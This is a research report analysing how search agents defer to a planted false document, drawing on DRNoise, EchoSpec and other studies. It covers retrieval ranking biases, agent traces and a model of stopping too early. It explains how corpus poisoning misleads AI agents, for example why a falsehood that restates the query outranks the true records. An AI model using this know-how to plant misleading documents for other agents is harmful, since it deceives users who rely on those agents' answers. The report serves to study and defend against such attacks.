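Either change was enough by itself on at least 30 tasks. In the direct-true condition, GPT-5.4 gave the planted value on only 29 of the 81 tasks, so it stopped giving that value on at least 39 of the original 68. In the full-context condition, it solved at least 59 of the 68. These two groups must share at least 39 + 59 − 68 = 30 tasks.

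The search agent's deference may depend both on the falsehood being easy to accept and on the evidence against it taking work to collect. If so, removing either condition would end the deference, and each could seem to be the whole cause. A plain statement of the truth reduces the work of collecting evidence, and so does a complete file of records.

Dividing the effect fairly would require a fourth result, for a model that receives all the records together with both the true and the false statement. *DRNoise* has the other three:

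| | The agent must search | The model receives all the records |
|---|---|---|
| Truth must be derived | 68 of 81 (84.0%) | 8 of 100 (8.0%) |
| Truth also stated | 29 of 81 (35.8%) | not tested |

One convention is to average each change's effect when made first with its effect when made second. Suppose the missing figure lies between zero and 8%, so that stating the truth does no harm once the model has all the records. Stating the truth would then account for 29% to 33% of the original deference, and supplying the records for 62% to 67%. The other 0% to 10% would remain after both changes. These shares are rough because the rates in the two columns have different denominators, and another convention would divide the overlap differently.

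The structural share of the 68 misled tasks depends on how it is defined. It is about half if it includes only the tasks corrected by a plain statement of the truth while the agent still has to search, and at least 59 tasks (87%) if it includes every task corrected by at least one change in presentation.

### A stated truth without a falsehood

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, come closest to measuring R, the accuracy with a stated truth and no falsehood. Their agents search 21 million passages of Wikipedia for answers to 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one passage. For each question, a language model wrote short, unsupported claims that answer it directly. The experimenters could add either a true or a false version to the collection, and the two differ only in the answer.

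The tests covered three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, as well as Search-R1, an agent trained to search by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Adding eight direct claims to the collection raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% when the claims were true and lowered it to 5–9% when they were false. Search-R1 normally averaged 2.49 searches per question, but only about 1.9 when the collection contained eight direct claims, whether true or false. This is consistent with an agent that stops at the first direct answer without checking whether it is right.

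These agents were still wrong on about half the questions even with eight statements of the truth, so R need not be close to 100. But GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and it solved most of the clean tasks without a stated truth. *DRNoise* also adds only one true report, not eight. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a higher figure, with a true hint leading all three models tested, including GPT-5.4, to choose the hinted option more than 88% of the time. Those models answered multiple-choice questions and did not have to search.

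*EchoSpec* also helps to separate whether the truth is stated directly from whether that statement matches the question. One question is in what year the person for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. The Wikipedia article on William Randolph Hearst gives the year, 1887, in a single sentence, but that sentence doesn't mention Flannery, so an agent can use it only after learning elsewhere that Flannery worked for Hearst. The false claims name both men and give the year as 1890.

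Adding three paraphrases of the original passage raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.2 and 2.3 points on the two sets of test questions. Adding eight true claims written to answer the question directly raised it by 35.1 and 23.7 points. The comparison isn't clean because the number of added texts differs, but it suggests that a plain sentence helps little unless it also fits the question the agent is asking. Fitting the question could also explain part of the gain from the true reports in *DRNoise*.

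A single false claim changed 29% to 48% of the answers that these agents had got right without it, which is close to GPT-5.4's 35.8% in the direct-true condition. Failure to find the truth explains only part of this. Yang and colleagues split the runs of Qwen2.5-7B and two further-trained versions of it by whether the agent had retrieved the passage with the true answer. The agents followed the single false claim 52% to 66% of the time when they had not retrieved the passage, and 27% to 39% of the time when they had.

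The experimenters conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, mainly because eight false claims misled such agents no more often than one did. This conclusion is generous, because agents that had found the true passage still followed the falsehood about a third of the time. The gap between agents that found the passage and those that didn't may also overstate the benefit of finding it, because agents probably found it more often on easier questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training.

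### A harmless passage as a control

The true reports may have helped merely by interrupting the agent's reliance on the false one, and there was no neutral extra document to test this. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) include such a control for a different kind of falsehood in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They asked a model a question without any documents, recorded its wrong answer and put that answer back into the conversation. They then gave the agent either a neutral passage or one that settled the question, and let it search.

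The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points over the neutral one for Qwen3.5 and by 22.4 points for Nemotron, so the gain came from the passage's content rather than the added text. Nemotron gained less partly because it used up its searches without giving an answer in 19 of 51 attempts, even with the decisive passage in its context. The test makes the objection less likely for *DRNoise* but doesn't settle it, because it covers only about 25 questions per model and the wrong answer came from the model's own earlier turn.

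The same experiment shows why adding a true document to a collection may not be enough. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the correct answer at the top of the first search results, the agents often didn't open it. Their search tool shows only a title and a short preview until the agent opens a page. Agents in *DRNoise* see a short report as soon as a search returns it, without having to open anything. A statement of the truth may therefore help less on the open web than it did in the direct-true condition.

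### The comparisons still missing

Repeating the direct-true test with other models would help to explain the result for GPT-5.4, but neither of these search experiments does this. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5, which deferred almost every time in the main experiment, seem to check the records even less than GPT-5.4 does. If they accept whichever direct answer they find, their deference should fall to around 50% when the two statements are equally easy to find. A rate well below 50% in the same collection would suggest that a second statement makes them check the records. Repeated runs would show how stable the 35.8% rate is and whether the same 29 tasks fail each time.

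The most informative missing comparison is a test in which the agent must derive the false answer as well as the true one. The direct-true test instead states both answers directly. In the supplier task, the new test would replace the ProcurementPulse article with altered records that make Orison look punctual and Brindle look late.

Such a test is hard to build. If two arrival logs give different times for the same delivery, the records no longer support a single answer, and an agent that chooses Orison hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experimenter would need to include evidence of which log to trust, such as a later correction that withdraws the altered one. GPT-5.4 would then have to do about as much work to reach the false answer as the true one. If it rarely chose Orison, the directness of the ProcurementPulse sentence would explain most of the original effect. If it chose Orison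 nearly as often as before, the problem would be how it weighs conflicting evidence, whatever form the evidence takes.

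## How search engines rank a stated answer above the records

The true reports may have helped GPT-5.4 partly because they were easy to find. A search engine scores documents by how well they match the query, not by whether they are true. The two common scoring methods, keyword search and dense retrieval, both rank a document higher if it repeats the question.

### Keyword search

BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for each query word that occurs in the document. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, give the formula as:

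score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. The weight IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, meaning those that fewer documents contain. The word t occurs f(t, d) times in document d, |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents.

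With k₁ = 1.2, a common setting, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes exactly its rarity weight to the score. A word that occurs nine times contributes 1.94 times its weight, and more repetition cannot raise this above 2.2 times. A document therefore gains more from containing many of the query's words than from repeating one of them.

The supplier question has twelve content words: *supplier*, *held*, *current*, *safety*, *certification*, *31*, *March*, *2024*, *delivered*, *three*, *shipments* and *time*. This table counts them in the three documents that *DRNoise* prints in full. The scores are calculated here assuming that all twelve words are equally rare and all three documents are of average length.

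| Document | Question words it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ProcurementPulse review | all twelve, including *supplier* nine times and *March* seven times | 14.8 |
| Accounts-payable table | *supplier* twice, *current* once | 2.4 |
| Vendor directory | *supplier* once, *March* once | 2.0 |

The real weights would change the scores, but the review would still rank above both records because it contains every question word that they contain, and more often. BM25 also ignores a word's meaning in context. The word *current* raises the accounts-payable table's score because the table lists accounts "in current use", which has nothing to do with safety certificates.

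An arrival log could rank even lower. A line such as "V-73, due 09:30, received 09:12" (an invented example) shares no content words with the question, although an agent needs such lines to check punctuality. Because the code V-73 is rare, keyword search would give it a large weight, but only if the query contains it. An agent that has read the directory can put the code in its query, and keyword search should then work well, but an agent that starts with the question's own words will probably find the review first.

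### Dense retrieval

Dense retrieval can match texts that have no words in common. A neural network called an encoder turns the query into a list of numbers, or vector, and does the same for each document. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q and e_d are the vectors for the query and the document. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training typically moves a question's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it, so the encoder can learn that "punctual" and "on time" mean much the same thing. The main *DRNoise* experiments use Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the encoder.

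This should help with the records, because a list of arrival times is recognisably about deliveries even if it never uses the word. But the encoder processes each document in advance, without the question or the other documents. When it encodes a log entry for V-73, it doesn't have the directory that links the code to Brindle Components. The vector can reflect that the entry concerns arrivals, but not that it helps to decide whether Brindle qualifies. The review's opening sentence, by contrast, almost restates the question with a name filled in.

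*CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes three levels of retrieval difficulty: matching words, matching meanings, and finding evidence whose relevance depends on implicit reasoning. For the supplier question, the false document is at the easiest level, and many of the records are at the hardest.

### The same agent with BM25

When *DRNoise* replaced dense retrieval with BM25, the number of tasks GPT-5.4 solved without false documents fell from 81 to 23. The model and the records were the same, so the drop came from the change of retriever alone. With the false documents added, GPT-5.4 solved none of the tasks. It gave the planted value on all 23 tasks that it had solved without them, and its searches had returned the false document every time.

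Conditional deference was therefore 23/23, or 100%, with BM25 and 68/81, or 84.0%, with dense retrieval. The two rates cover different tasks, so the higher rate doesn't mean that BM25 makes the agent more likely to defer. The 23 tasks are those whose records the agent could find by keyword, and they may be more or less vulnerable to a false document than the rest.

Suppose the agent had also solved the same 23 tasks with dense retrieval, where it avoided the planted value on 13 of its 81 clean successes. Its deference on those 23 tasks could then be anywhere from 43% (10/23), if they included all 13, to the same 100% as with the other retriever, if they included none. We can't tell from the published totals where in that range it falls. The sample is also small, and 23 out of 23 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 86% (the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval). The test does show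 that the false document's advantage doesn't depend on dense retrieval.

### Facts that documents only imply

Other experiments test retrievers without an agent. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) uses simple questions whose answers the documents only imply. For a question about which bag costs $1,600, the relevant text prices a Prada bag at $2,000 and describes a Gucci bag as 20% cheaper. Other questions depend on relative dates, such as "seven days ago", or on general knowledge, such as which country Big Ben is in. Each search covered 1,500 generated chats or forum posts, only one of which was relevant.

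These studies usually report nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of a retriever's first ten results. With a single relevant document at rank r, the score is 100 / log₂(r + 1), or zero if r is greater than 10. First place scores 100, second place 63 and tenth place 29. BM25 averaged 12.2 on *ImpliRet*, and the best of the six retrievers, Dragon+, averaged 14.9.

The documents come in groups of 30 that share a speaker or a forum topic. A retriever that found the right group but ordered it randomly would average 15.1, so most of these systems seem to have matched names and topics and inferred almost nothing. ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning tasks, did better on forum posts, at 20.5, but scored only 6.8 on chats.

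The relevant documents were not hard to understand. Three language models that received only the right document reproduced 82% to 93% of the words in the correct answers. But *ImpliRet* has no version in which the same documents state their facts outright, so it can't separate the difficulty of an implied fact from the difficulty of choosing among 30 similar documents.

*Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation* (2025) reports that standard retrieval achieved F1 scores of 34.0% and 38.4% on two sets of conversations without implicit reasoning, but 12.7% and 5.6% on two sets of implicit facts. (F1 combines the share of relevant material that a search finds with the share of its results that are relevant.) The comparison is rough because the conversations come from different datasets and may differ in other ways.

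More recent work uses BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,398 real questions that require reasoning to connect them with the relevant documents. Abdallah and colleagues tested 14 retrievers on it. BM25 scored 14.5, and the best system, Diver, scored 29.4. Dense retrievers have scored up to 59.0 on BEIR, an older benchmark of more ordinary searches. Having a language model reason about the question before the search helped the strongest retrievers less and sometimes lowered scores in mathematics and coding. The retrievers' own scores also poorly predicted whether a search had succeeded, so an agent couldn't rely on a high score as evidence of success.

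Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, argue that results on many benchmarks, including BRIGHT, now show signs of saturation. They measure how much harder it is to find a relevant document than to recognise one:

gap = V − R

R is the best score that practical search systems achieve. V is the score of a strong language model that reads and ranks a large pool of candidate documents. The experimenters add to this pool any relevant documents that the searches missed. On a set of competition mathematics problems from BRIGHT, the dense retriever Gemini-Embedding-2 scored 20, while GPT-5.2 scored 84 by ranking such a pool. On the questions of BrowseComp-Plus, which supplies the background documents for *DRNoise*, search systems achieved much of V. They did badly on all five of the new *OBLIQ-Bench* tasks, such as finding tweets that imply a stance without expressing it, and often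 scored close to zero.

GPT-5.4 also did better on the clean tasks of *DRNoise* when it didn't have to search for the records. Finding these records may be harder in one respect than finding ironic tweets, because a good reader can recognise an ironic tweet from the tweet alone, whereas no reader can tell that a log entry for V-73 concerns Brindle without having seen the directory. Using a stronger model to rank documents one at a time may therefore help less with records than with tweets.

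### Exact words, short documents and repetition

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) isolated some of the features that raise a document's score by comparing pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 pairs per test. Dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the evidence near the beginning, or repeated the name in the question. They also favoured exact matches, so a query about "NYC" scored higher against a document with "NYC" than against one with "New York City". Matching vendor codes to names is harder, because an encoder can learn from its training data that NYC is New York City but not that V-73 is Brindle Components.

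A combined test used pairs of documents. One document repeated the name from the question without answering it, and the other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers, including two newer designs that use more computation, ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a wrong answer to the repetitive document, five of six retrievers ranked that document first in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8%.

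Only some of this applies to *DRNoise*. Surrounding the answer with eight unrelated sentences puts the evidence at an extreme disadvantage, but the supplier records are short and keep to one subject. The vendor directory is also much shorter than the ProcurementPulse review, so a bias towards short documents should help the directory. The review more likely ranks higher because of exact wording and repetition.

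Some of these biases may come from training data rather than from the design of dense retrievers. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained eight base models on examples with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end of the document. The resulting retrievers did best when the evidence was where it had been in training. ModernBERT-large, when trained on early evidence, scored 77.8 on early evidence and 44.7 on late evidence. When trained on late evidence, it scored 47.5 on early evidence and 74.3 on late evidence. The bias towards exact wording could have a similar origin, but the experiment did not test this.

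### Passages that name a familiar answer

Retrievers can also favour a passage because it names an answer that their underlying language model already associates with the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers for this bias, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The tests used facts for which the underlying model, before seeing any passage, gave the familiar answer a higher probability than an alternative. For example, the familiar answer for the citizenship of the politician Mukul Roy is India, and the alternative is Bulgaria.

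The first test paired "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with the same sentence about Bulgaria. If the country had no effect on ranking, each sentence would come first half the time. Across 1,000 such pairs per retriever, the sentence with the familiar answer came first in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the highest rate. Ranking the familiar answer first is hardly a fault if that answer is true.

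A more revealing test paired "Mukul Roy died in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Only the second sentence is relevant to a question about citizenship, so a retriever that ranked by relevance would always put it first. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the sentence with the familiar answer (here, India) higher in 65.0% of pairs, and the other retrievers did so in 36.6% to 56.5%. Among the half of the facts where the underlying model most strongly favoured the familiar answer, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's rate rose to 75.0%.

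These rates would probably be lower for a random sample of facts, because the experimenters selected cases in which the model already favoured the familiar answer. The rates also varied greatly with the type of fact, ranging for Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is. However, all eight retrievers also favoured the familiar answer on natural questions with several correct answers, so the bias is not just a preference for true statements over false ones.

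It can't explain the supplier result, because an encoder has no reason to associate Orison with the question more strongly than Brindle. On the open web, it could raise the rank of any well-known answer, whether true, false or outdated.

### How far ranking explains the effect

Ranking makes the falsehood easy to find and a complete evidence route hard to assemble. The search has to return the false document only once, but a route in *DRNoise* has about eight records. If each record had a 90% chance of turning up at some point in the search, independently of the others, all eight would turn up only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

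But ranking can't explain why the response to the false document changes with its presentation. GPT-5.4 followed the anonymous forum post much less often than the trade review, although its searches returned the post on 99 of 100 tasks. The model must have weighted the two documents differently after finding them, unless the post tended to appear much lower in the results. Ranking also played no part in the full-context condition, where GPT-5.4 still gave the planted value on eight tasks.

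GPT-5.4 gave the planted value in at least two of its searches even after the results included a record that refuted it. A better search engine could not have prevented those errors by finding the refutation, because the agent already had it.

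## What agents search for, find and ignore

Every run of a search agent leaves a trace, a log of its queries and the text each search returned. *DRNoise* reports these figures from the traces of GPT-5.4's baseline runs, with 100 runs in each condition.

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved at least one true record | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that retrieved the false document | 0 | 100 |
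| Runs that retrieved a complete evidence route | 45 | 16 |
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The false document reduced the average number of searches per run by more than a third. Each search returns five documents, so an average run received about 36 results without the false document and about 23 with it. An evidence route has about eight records, so the shorter runs could still return a full route, but they left much less room for repeats and dead ends.

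We would expect these figures from an agent that stops searching once it finds a direct answer, but stopping early may not have caused the wrong answers. The model may have accepted the false document and searched less as a result, in which case a longer search could have ended in the same answer.

### Runs with a complete route

GPT-5.4 had retrieved a complete route on only 10 of the 68 tasks where the false document misled it, but this count probably understates how often it had enough evidence to answer correctly. In the clean condition, it solved 81 tasks and retrieved a complete route on only 45, so at least 36 of its correct answers came without one. An agent can answer correctly without a complete route by combining records from both routes, by ruling out the wrong candidates without confirming everything about the right one, or by guessing.

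Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the 10 misled runs that retrieved a complete route. Only 16 noisy runs retrieved one, and at least 10 of them (63%) ended in the planted answer. When the same model received all the records at once, it gave the planted answer on 8% of tasks. Even with so few runs, the gap is too large to attribute to chance (the Wilson intervals are about 39% to 82% and 4% to 15%). Records found at different points in a search seem to help the model much less than records it receives together. The comparison isn't exact, because the full-context test also changed other things and the 16 tasks may be unusual.

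Among the 84 noisy runs without a complete route, between 85% and 92% gave the planted answer. The exact share is unknown because the published counts don't include separate outcomes for the other six complete-route runs. A complete route may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all.

### Three runs in detail

The experimenters also read three of GPT-5.4's runs closely. They picked these runs by hand to illustrate different situations, so the examples don't show how common each situation is. The agent solved all three tasks in the clean condition and gave the planted answer in the noisy one.

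In one task, the agent had to find the code name linked to a particular experiment and temperature. GPT-5.4 searched twice and both times got the false document and the same four records. The records covered the reagent lot, the vial prefix, the chamber and the code name for each archive key. None connected the experiment and temperature to an archive key, so the true answer, Blue Heron, and the planted one, Silver Larch, were both still possible. The agent answered "Silver Larch" without trying a different query. In the clean condition, it searched four times and found Blue Heron.

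Another task asks which branch had commissioned solar power, online battery storage, and a June outage that ended in under two hours. GPT-5.4 answered "Brookmere" after four searches, although one of the records it had retrieved listed Brookmere's battery as under maintenance in June, which rules the branch out. It is less clear whether the agent could have identified the right branch, Ashgate, because that depends on whether its records covered every candidate. In the clean condition, it found Ashgate after eight searches.

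The third run, from a second supplier task, is the hardest to excuse. The task asks about safety certificates on 30 April 2024 and three April deliveries. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings held a current certificate and had delivered all three shipments on time. It also had records showing that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 was received at 12:06, and that another candidate's certificate had expired. If the task's list of candidates is complete, these records identify Palisade as the answer and rule out Rook. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, and the agent then answered "Rook Machining". In the clean condition, it had reached Palisade after five searches.

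Another search might well have settled the code name. The April supplier run failed even though it already had all the information needed and was longer than the successful run on the same task. *DRNoise* accounts for both kinds of failure with a formula that uses separate error rates for runs with and without a refutation.

### Searching further when sources disagree

Shah and Ozgur, whose false article cut GPT-5's accuracy by 47 points, report that agents rarely look for more sources when they find two in conflict, as a careful researcher would. Their main evidence is the average number of tool calls, which counts both searches and articles opened. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 calls per question in the standard condition and 6.61 in the adversarial one, far below its limit.

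On average, the false article didn't lead to much more searching. Shah and Ozgur don't report how often an agent that noticed a conflict searched again, and that rate can't be worked out from the averages. Some runs could have searched considerably more while others gave up early. For example, if the false article led GPT-5 to stop after two calls on a fifth of the questions, it would have averaged about 7.8 calls on the rest. The standard condition also contains false claims, so it isn't a conflict-free baseline.

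Shah and Ozgur describe most of the searches as shallow, but in the adversarial condition GPT-5 made at least five calls on 62% of questions, and o3 did so on 42%. GPT-5 answered only 18.2% correctly, so it made five or more calls and was still wrong on at least about 44% of its attempts, which is more than half of its wrong answers. Too little searching can't fully explain those errors unless five calls is still too few.

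The additional articles did not always help, as GPT-5's wrong answers about the invented law showed. GPT-4o made six calls on a question about computing standards and then cited standards that existed only in the false article. GPT-5 made 162 calls in one run but failed to put a series of regulatory events in order. o1 made ten calls on a question about the pricing of computing power, then replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information. The last two were failures to put evidence together, and neither clearly involved deference to a false claim.

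The false document shortened GPT-5.4's searches in *DRNoise* but left GPT-5's about the same length in the artificial worlds. This is probably because the artificial worlds already contain many direct statements, so an agent can stop early with or without the false document, while in *DRNoise* the false document provides the first direct answer. This explanation is only plausible, because the models and counting methods also differ.

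Search agents don't generally stop early. On the ordinary hard questions of BrowseComp-Plus, Liu and Zhu found that useful evidence often appeared early and that agents then kept searching but gained little. The short searches in *DRNoise* are probably due more to the ready-made answer than to a general tendency to stop early.

### Persisting with a poor search

An agent can also waste effort by following up search results that are clearly useless. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this to "inertia bias", a model's tendency to judge search results less critically when it ran the search itself. The researchers built a benchmark, IBIS, to measure this bias. A language model wrote factual questions and a search query for each, and three people judged the summaries that Google returned. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.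 In 245 of these, the summaries were clearly irrelevant and the correct action was to search again. In the other 209, at least one result looked relevant and the correct action was to open a page.

Each model was given the same results in two versions, one in which the conversation showed the model making the search itself and one in which the results appeared as outside information. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

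| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 62 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 59 | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 25 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen3-Max | 26 | 41 | 98 | 97 |

Every model was 14 to 39 points worse at rejecting irrelevant results when the search appeared to be its own, though the same model could often identify the results as poor when they came from elsewhere. When a model was right in one version and wrong in the other, 91.9% of the changes were in the direction inertia predicts. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether 18 surface features of the results, such as length and overlap with the query, could predict these changes, but the predictions were no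 better than chance.

But the models also opened relevant results more often when the search appeared to be their own. Part of the effect is therefore a greater readiness to open any page. A standard measure, d′, separates this readiness from the ability to tell good results from bad:

d′ = z(share of relevant results opened) − z(share of irrelevant results opened)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The d′ values that follow were calculated from the published scores, with every error treated as the opposite choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's d′ is 2.40 with its own search and 2.42 with outside information. The values are 1.15 and 1.30 for GPT-4.1, and 1.59 and 2.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude therefore judged relevance about equally well in both conditions, while Gemini did worse with its own search. The readiness may come partly from the format, because opening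 a page usually follows a search call. The queries were fixed in advance, so the models were mostly judging searches that only appeared to be theirs.

Zhang and colleagues also manually examined a GPT-4.1 agent's runs on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. The agent followed irrelevant results in 24.0% of its searches, which led to wrong conclusions in 13.5% of its sub-tasks. The analysis included no comparison runs with outside information, so we can't tell how much of this came from inertia.

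In IBIS, inertia means continuing to read where there is nothing to find, and there is no planted answer to accept. *DRNoise* uses the similar phrase "verification inertia" for a different mistake, deferring to a direct answer without checking it against the records. The false answer in *DRNoise* comes from an outside document, and agents that accept it tend to stop searching.

The two could still combine. Once an agent has provisionally settled on Rook Machining, Rook is its own conclusion, and the agent may give too little weight to the late delivery. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes a similar run without a planted document. The agent linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without any supporting evidence, and kept collecting material about them even though it retrieved facts that contradicted the question's conditions.

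### Late findings and isolated facts

Commercial research agents also leave much of what they retrieve unused. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited five commercial agents and one open-source agent. They grouped retrieved passages by content and counted a group as used if any of its passages supported a claim the agent wrote. The agents used far fewer passages in the later stages of a run, even when the later documents were more relevant.

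The agents were also more likely to ignore a fact that few passages mentioned. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. This could be a problem for records, where a late delivery may appear in only one log entry. However, the test questions had already led other agents to make many errors, so the rates are probably higher than usual. An agent may also ignore something it finds late in its search because it already has what it needs.

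These results don't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents were most likely to adopt a false conclusion when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Zhan and colleagues counted how much retrieved material an agent used at each stage, and an agent can use little of its late material but still be swayed by one document that states a striking conclusion.

### What a trace leaves open

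A trace shows what text was available to the agent before it answered. It shows that the code-name run lacked a refutation and the April supplier run had one, but not what the model noticed or understood. GPT-5.4 may have overlooked the 12:06 arrival, failed to compare it with the 11:30 deadline, or understood that Rook was late and trusted the false document anyway. The search results would look the same in all three cases.

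The model's written reasoning gives some further evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) counts a supporting passage as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds, and finds that agents often fail this test. But a model can mention a fact without giving it any weight, or rely on one without mentioning it. Some reasoning is also hidden. Zhan and colleagues could not assess the planning of Grok, a commercial agent, because its interface doesn't display it.

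A better test of whether the retrieved text was sufficient would be to give it to the model again without the rest of the run. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) uses this arrangement to improve answers. After the search ends, a separate call to the same model receives only the question and the retrieved source text. Running this test on GPT-5.4's 68 misled runs, with the false document left in, would show how many the model could solve from what it had already found. A correct answer in the April supplier task, for example, would suggest that something in the agent's earlier reasoning had caused the error. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the evidence might be incomplete or the model might still follow the stated claim.

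A trace also doesn't show whether a longer search would have changed the answer. Retrieving more material doesn't always help. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20 in conversations that already contained a wrong answer. The share of documents containing the right answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). However, the study tested more results per search rather than more searches, and an agent can use what it learns from one search in the next.

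*Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures this kind of influence by changing what a search returns and observing what the agent does next. A document that contains no part of the answer can still matter greatly if it supplies the term the next query needs to succeed. In the first supplier task, the vendor directory does this by giving the agent the code V-73. Removing the directory from one set of results would show how much the rest of the search depended on it.

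An experimenter could test whether stopping early caused an error by restarting a run at the point where the agent answered and making it search several more times. In the code-name run, the agent might then correct its answer if it found the missing link to the archive key. More searching would be much less likely to help in the April supplier run, because the agent had already seen the late delivery twice.

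## A mathematical model of stopping too early

*DRNoise* includes a probability model that distinguishes stopping before finding a refutation from finding one but still giving the planted answer, the errors in the code-name and April supplier runs.

The model starts at the point where the agent has read the false claim but nothing that refutes it. Before each further search, the agent either stops and answers or carries on. Let r be the chance that it meets a refutation before it stops. Let δ₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer if it has met no refutation, and δ₁ the chance that it does so if it has met one. The overall chance of the false answer is then:

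d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Suppose r is 40%, δ₀ is 90% and δ₁ is 20%. The agent then gives the false answer 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). If it searched well enough to raise r to 80%, the rate would fall to 34%. If it searched no better but never ignored a refutation, the rate would fall only to 54%. These numbers are invented. The paper gives no worked examples, so all those that follow are calculated for this report.

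The formula is true of any agent, so we can't predict anything from it without values for its variables. The full-context test gives a value for δ₁. The model has a refutation from the start of that test, so r is 1 and d equals δ₁, which was 8% for GPT-5.4. At least 10 of the 16 complete-route runs gave the planted answer, which suggests that δ₁ may be much higher during a search.

### The chance of finding a refutation in time

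To say more about r, the paper divides the work of refuting the claim into m stages. Refuting Orison might take two: finding its code, V-18, and then a late V-18 delivery. Three other quantities matter:

- s, the highest chance that the agent stops at any given decision while the claim is still unrefuted;
- p, the lowest chance that a search, if the agent makes one, completes at least one more stage;
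- B, the number of searches the agent has left.

The chance of reaching a refutation before stopping is then at least:

r ≥ Σ C(t − 1, m − 1) · [(1 − s)p]^m · [(1 − s)(1 − p)]^(t − m), summed from t = m to t = B

Here t is the number of the search that completes the refutation. By then the agent has made m searches that advanced a stage and t − m that didn't, and it has chosen to continue every time. The term C(t − 1, m − 1) counts the orders in which this can happen, given that the last search must advance a stage.

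Take m = 2, B = 4, p = 0.5 and s = 0.2. At each decision, the agent continues and advances with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, continues without advancing with probability 0.4, and stops with probability 0.2. It completes the refutation on the second search with probability 0.4² = 0.160, on the third with probability 2 × 0.4³ = 0.128, and on the fourth with probability 3 × 0.4⁴ = 0.077. The total probability of completing the refutation within four searches is 0.365.

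With an unlimited budget, the agent eventually either advances or stops at each stage. It advances with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, so it gets through both stages with probability 4/9, or 0.444, and stops too soon more than half the time.

| Chance of stopping, s | r with 4 searches | r with 10 searches | r with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
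| 0 | 68.8% | 98.9% | 100% |

Halving the chance of stopping does more for this agent than removing the limit on its searches. Raising the limit only helps an agent that would otherwise reach it, and GPT-5.4 usually stopped far short. Once an agent has answered, it can't use its remaining searches unless something outside it reopens the task, as a supervising program does in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026).

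Making the agent continue doesn't help either if p is very low. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* on 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three conditions. They forced a search agent to keep going when it tried to finish, which added about 27 turns per question. The share of answers with at least one unsupported condition fell from 76.3% to 52.9%, but accuracy rose only from 39.1% to 41.3%. The agent mostly spent the extra turns confirming answers that were already right, and it considered fewer new candidates per turn than before. These searches had no planted false answers, so the test shows only that longer searching can be unproductive.

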